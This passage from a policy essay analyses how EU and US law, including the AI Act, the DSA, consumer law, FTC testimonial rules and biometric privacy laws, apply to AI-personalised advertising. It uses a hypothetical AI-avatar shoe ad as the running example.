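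A subliminal technique works below awareness, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines free choice, for instance by playing background sounds that make people anxious. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. None of these requires intent, so a system that learned to manipulate from its training data can count. The guidelines give "personalised manipulation" as an example, where a system uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, to the point of significant harm. Joan might satisfy this element because the ad presents an invented woman's experience as real.

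Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The Commission draws on consumer law, where authorities ask how an average consumer would be likely to react. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they may instead examine its effect on a specific individual. This suits tailored ads, since a message that has no effect on most people may exploit one person's fear. But it also makes proof harder, because most experiments on tailoring report average effects, which don't show whether a particular person would have made the same choice without it.

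The harm requirement excludes most advertising from the ban. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities weigh its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. A system that persuaded a million people to waste €5 each would therefore probably escape the ban, despite costing them €5 million in total.

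Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, but it has the same harm requirement. The Commission's examples include pushing unnecessary insurance on older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and targeting ads for predatory loans at people in low-income postcodes who are in financial trouble. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). Fellside used Ruth's age to choose Joan's age, which is different from exploiting a vulnerability that comes with age.

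The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. The guidelines add that using AI to personalise ads to people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) concluded that advertisers need not be too concerned as long as they avoid the prohibited techniques. Amendments in July 2026 added prohibited categories (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but the two that the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

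### EU consumer and data law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading and aggressive selling, does not require significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way. The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including falsely posing as a consumer and using false consumer endorsements, and both could apply to Joan.

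The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal ads in the media it covers. The ban does not require proof of harm.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data to target ads. This is usually consent, though a company's "legitimate interests" sometimes suffice, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. People can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling (analysing data to infer or predict things about them). A separate law generally requires consent for tracking cookies.

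The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions. It also bans them from showing profile-based ads to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. A user's consent doesn't lift either ban. Platforms must also disclose on whose behalf an ad is shown and the main criteria used to target it.

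These rules don't stop Instagram from guessing that an adult who has consented likes plain outdoor photographs. The sensitive categories cover facts that people have historically suffered for, which don't include a taste in photographs or a fear of looking foolish at a race, even if these are more useful for selling shoes.

### Political ads

The EU's regulation on political advertising has imposed stricter rules since 10 October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target a political ad online must have collected the data directly from the person and obtained explicit consent specifically for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling with sensitive data, even with consent. Each ad also needs a notice with details such as who paid for it and whether it was targeted.

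Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU around the time the regulation took effect, arguing that its requirements were unworkable. Meta also stopped accepting ads about social issues. The withdrawals removed the most convenient tools for microtargeting voters, but also a cheap way for small parties and charities to reach people. Campaigns can still publish unpaid posts, and the platforms' recommendation software determines who sees them.

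### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to consider it before it can become law, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for the switch, because the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU.

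Three parts matter most for personalised persuasion:

- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar rule, but only for platforms, and with large exceptions.
- Article 12 would extend the DSA's two limits on profiling to traders in general, so they would also cover Fellside's own app.
- Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices for people a trader knows to be minors or vulnerable.

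Articles 12 and 13 don't require traders to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also lets a company avoid the duty by not finding out.

Article 12 leaves out the most relevant rule, a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had preferred. The general test of unfairness does change, to recognise that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. But the wording requires a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, so it might cover a bereavement but probably not a tiring week.

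### False testimonials in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against commercial practices that are deceptive, meaning they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. If an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits, which would be hard to show for a tailored shoe ad.

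The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the law to testimonials. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. If an ad implies that it shows actual consumers, the advertiser should use actual consumers or clearly disclose that the people shown are not. The Guides are not binding, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive ad unless the ad breaks a specific rule.

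A rule like this has covered testimonials since October 2024. It forbids businesses from creating reviews or testimonials that give the false impression that the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. Businesses that knowingly break it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Joan's testimonial is close to what the rule forbids.

Fellside's best defence is that everybody knows ads use actors. The rule covers only messages that consumers are likely to take as a real customer's experience, and many would see a polished brand video as a dramatisation. A viewer survey could help settle whether they do. The defence is weaker for an ad that imitates an ordinary person's post, because such an ad works by making people forget they are watching an actor.

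In August 2026, a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, said that an avatar by its nature "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits" (MediaPost, *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*, 2026). The previous month, *The New York Times* had reported finding hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. The NAD can't impose fines, but it can refer companies to the FTC.

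The official's argument is stronger than a complaint about missing labels, because no version of Joan could run in Harrows, though a human actor in her role might. Avatars could still advertise shoes under this argument. Joan could truthfully say that the heel is cushioned, or appear in a story that viewers understand to be fiction.

### Biometric privacy and federal preemption

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection for bodily data depends on the state. The best-known state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent, or $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional. Texas has a similar law that only its Attorney General can enforce, and in 2024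 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over facial recognition.

These laws were designed for identification by familiar means. The Illinois list omits pupil size, heart rate and patterns of movement, although movement can identify a headset's wearer. Heller's complaint that biometric law mostly doesn't cover what bodies reveal about preferences therefore still applies to Illinois. Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closer to addressing that complaint. It covers vital signs, as well as health information that software infers from other data, and generally requires consent for uses beyond what the consumer asked for.

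Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, and this could remove some state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for legislation to override them. His order can't repeal state laws, and states have continued to legislate. California's governor signed the state's synthetic-performer law nine months after it. Biometric privacy laws are less obvious targets, since they apply whether or not a company uses AI.

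### AI developers' own rules

Developers' safety frameworks deal with persuasion only at an extreme scale. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

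OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework since 2023. It removed the category in April 2025, when it limited the framework to dangers on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Its usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, or using its services for political campaigning.

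Neither framework would affect Joan. A usage policy could, if Fellside had an OpenAI model write her false testimonial, but OpenAI would first have to notice. The misuse would be hard to detect from the text alone, because the same two sentences would be harmless in a short story.

### The shoe ad under each rule

For the EU rules, suppose that Ruth lives in Dublin instead of Ohio.

| Rule | Is the original ad allowed? | Reason |
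|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Yes | No significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, vulnerable people | Yes | Matching Ruth's age doesn't exploit a weakness |
| GDPR | If the platform has a legal basis | Usually Ruth's consent |
| DSA | Yes | Ruth is an adult, and a running goal is not sensitive data |
| EU consumer law | Probably not, if Joan seems a real customer | False endorsement |
| FTC rule on testimonials | Probably not, on the same condition | Joan does not exist |
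| US biometric laws | Yes | The ad uses no bodily data |

If Ruth were fifteen, the DSA would forbid Instagram from using her profile to choose the ad once Instagram was reasonably certain of her age. Instagram could still show the ad beside running videos, because that choice would be based on the videos' subject rather than her profile. In the United States, the federal children's privacy law protects only children under thirteen. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, bans targeted advertising to anyone a company knows or should know is under eighteen. The AI Act would treat Ruth's youth as a possible vulnerability, but its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would apply only if Fellside was likely to cause her significant harm.

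The answer also changes for an adult when an ad relies on a health inference. Suppose the software infers from Ruth's clicks that she has a sore knee and shows her the cushioned heel for that reason. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals sensitive facts counts as sensitive, so the DSA would probably forbid this targeting. A breach would be much harder to prove if the model had only learned that people who click on one shoe tend to click on another, and had stored nothing about knees. In the United States, the FTC has acted against companies that shared health data with advertisers after promising not to, including the therapy service BetterHelp in 2023. Washington's law would cover the inference itself, though not for someone in Ohio.

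The Commission's guidelines describe an emotion recognition system that secretly infers consumers' feelings and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The guidelines call this manipulation, but Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it only if it is also likely to cause significant harm. The Act's separate ban on inferring emotions applies to work and education and doesn't protect customers, as Inside Privacy explains. If Joan used Ruth's glasses to infer her feelings from her pupils and steered her towards the Harrow, the main EU protections would be data law and the duty to tell Ruth about the emotion recognition. Article 5 could apply if Joan steered her into a ruinous loan.

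If Joan instead urged people to vote for a candidate who promises more running paths, the ad could not use the shoe company's profile of Ruth in the EU without her separate consent to political targeting, and neither Google nor Meta would sell the ad space. In the United States, the ad would be easier to defend than the shoe ad, because the FTC's rules cover commerce and the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly. A fake customer could therefore carry more legal risk than a fake voter, even though the latter might influence an election.

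### The case for stricter limits

Some critics want to ban the profiling itself. In the commentary *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026), Meineck objects that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would still let advertisers sort people by whether they are poor or think of themselves as losers. He argues that the data collection amounts to mass surveillance and threatens national security. He proposes contextual advertising instead, such as ads for sports gear in a fitness app.

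Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make anyone vulnerable for a while, and companies can infer such states from behaviour. The DSA Observatory (2026) wanted the new law to state explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches a trader's professional duties. Rosenberg would require virtual spokespeople in augmented reality to say when they are delivering targeted promotion and to name the sponsor.

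Apple, Google, TikTok and others replied in the public consultation that existing EU law covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. This is partly true, since consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive selling. But the DSA's limits on profiling apply only to platforms, and neither they nor the AI Act would stop an ordinary retailer from timing an expensive offer for the evening when a customer is most vulnerable.

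A better reply is that tailoring usually adds little, so a ban justified by the claim that tailored messages are irresistible would rest on weak evidence. This is a better answer to Rosenberg than to Meineck, who objects to the surveillance. If profiling barely improves persuasion, there is less reason to accept the data collection. Advertisers would still lose something from a ban, because profiles also help them find people who already want running shoes, and a small seller can't afford to show its ad to everyone.

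Tailoring also serves purposes that most people support. Accurately tailored charity posts raised more money than generic ones in one of the two experiments by Caffier and colleagues, and a smoker with asthma may benefit from a letter about asthma. A ban on all use of health data in persuasion would prevent that letter. The AI Act avoids this problem by making harm the test, and the Commission's guidelines would even permit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Consent can also separate these cases, since a patient who asks her clinic for advice based on her records has not agreed to let a shoe company guess her diagnosis.

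I think the strongest candidate for a new rule is a ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerability, which the Commission dropped. It would still allow Ruth's shoe ad and the asthma letter. But it would be hard to enforce, because an ad delivery system that predicts clicks can learn to show loan ads to desperate people without anyone labelling them desperate. A rule that depends on what the company knows would miss this. Regulators would have to test the system's results, for example by checking whether people who have just missed a payment see far more loan ads than others.
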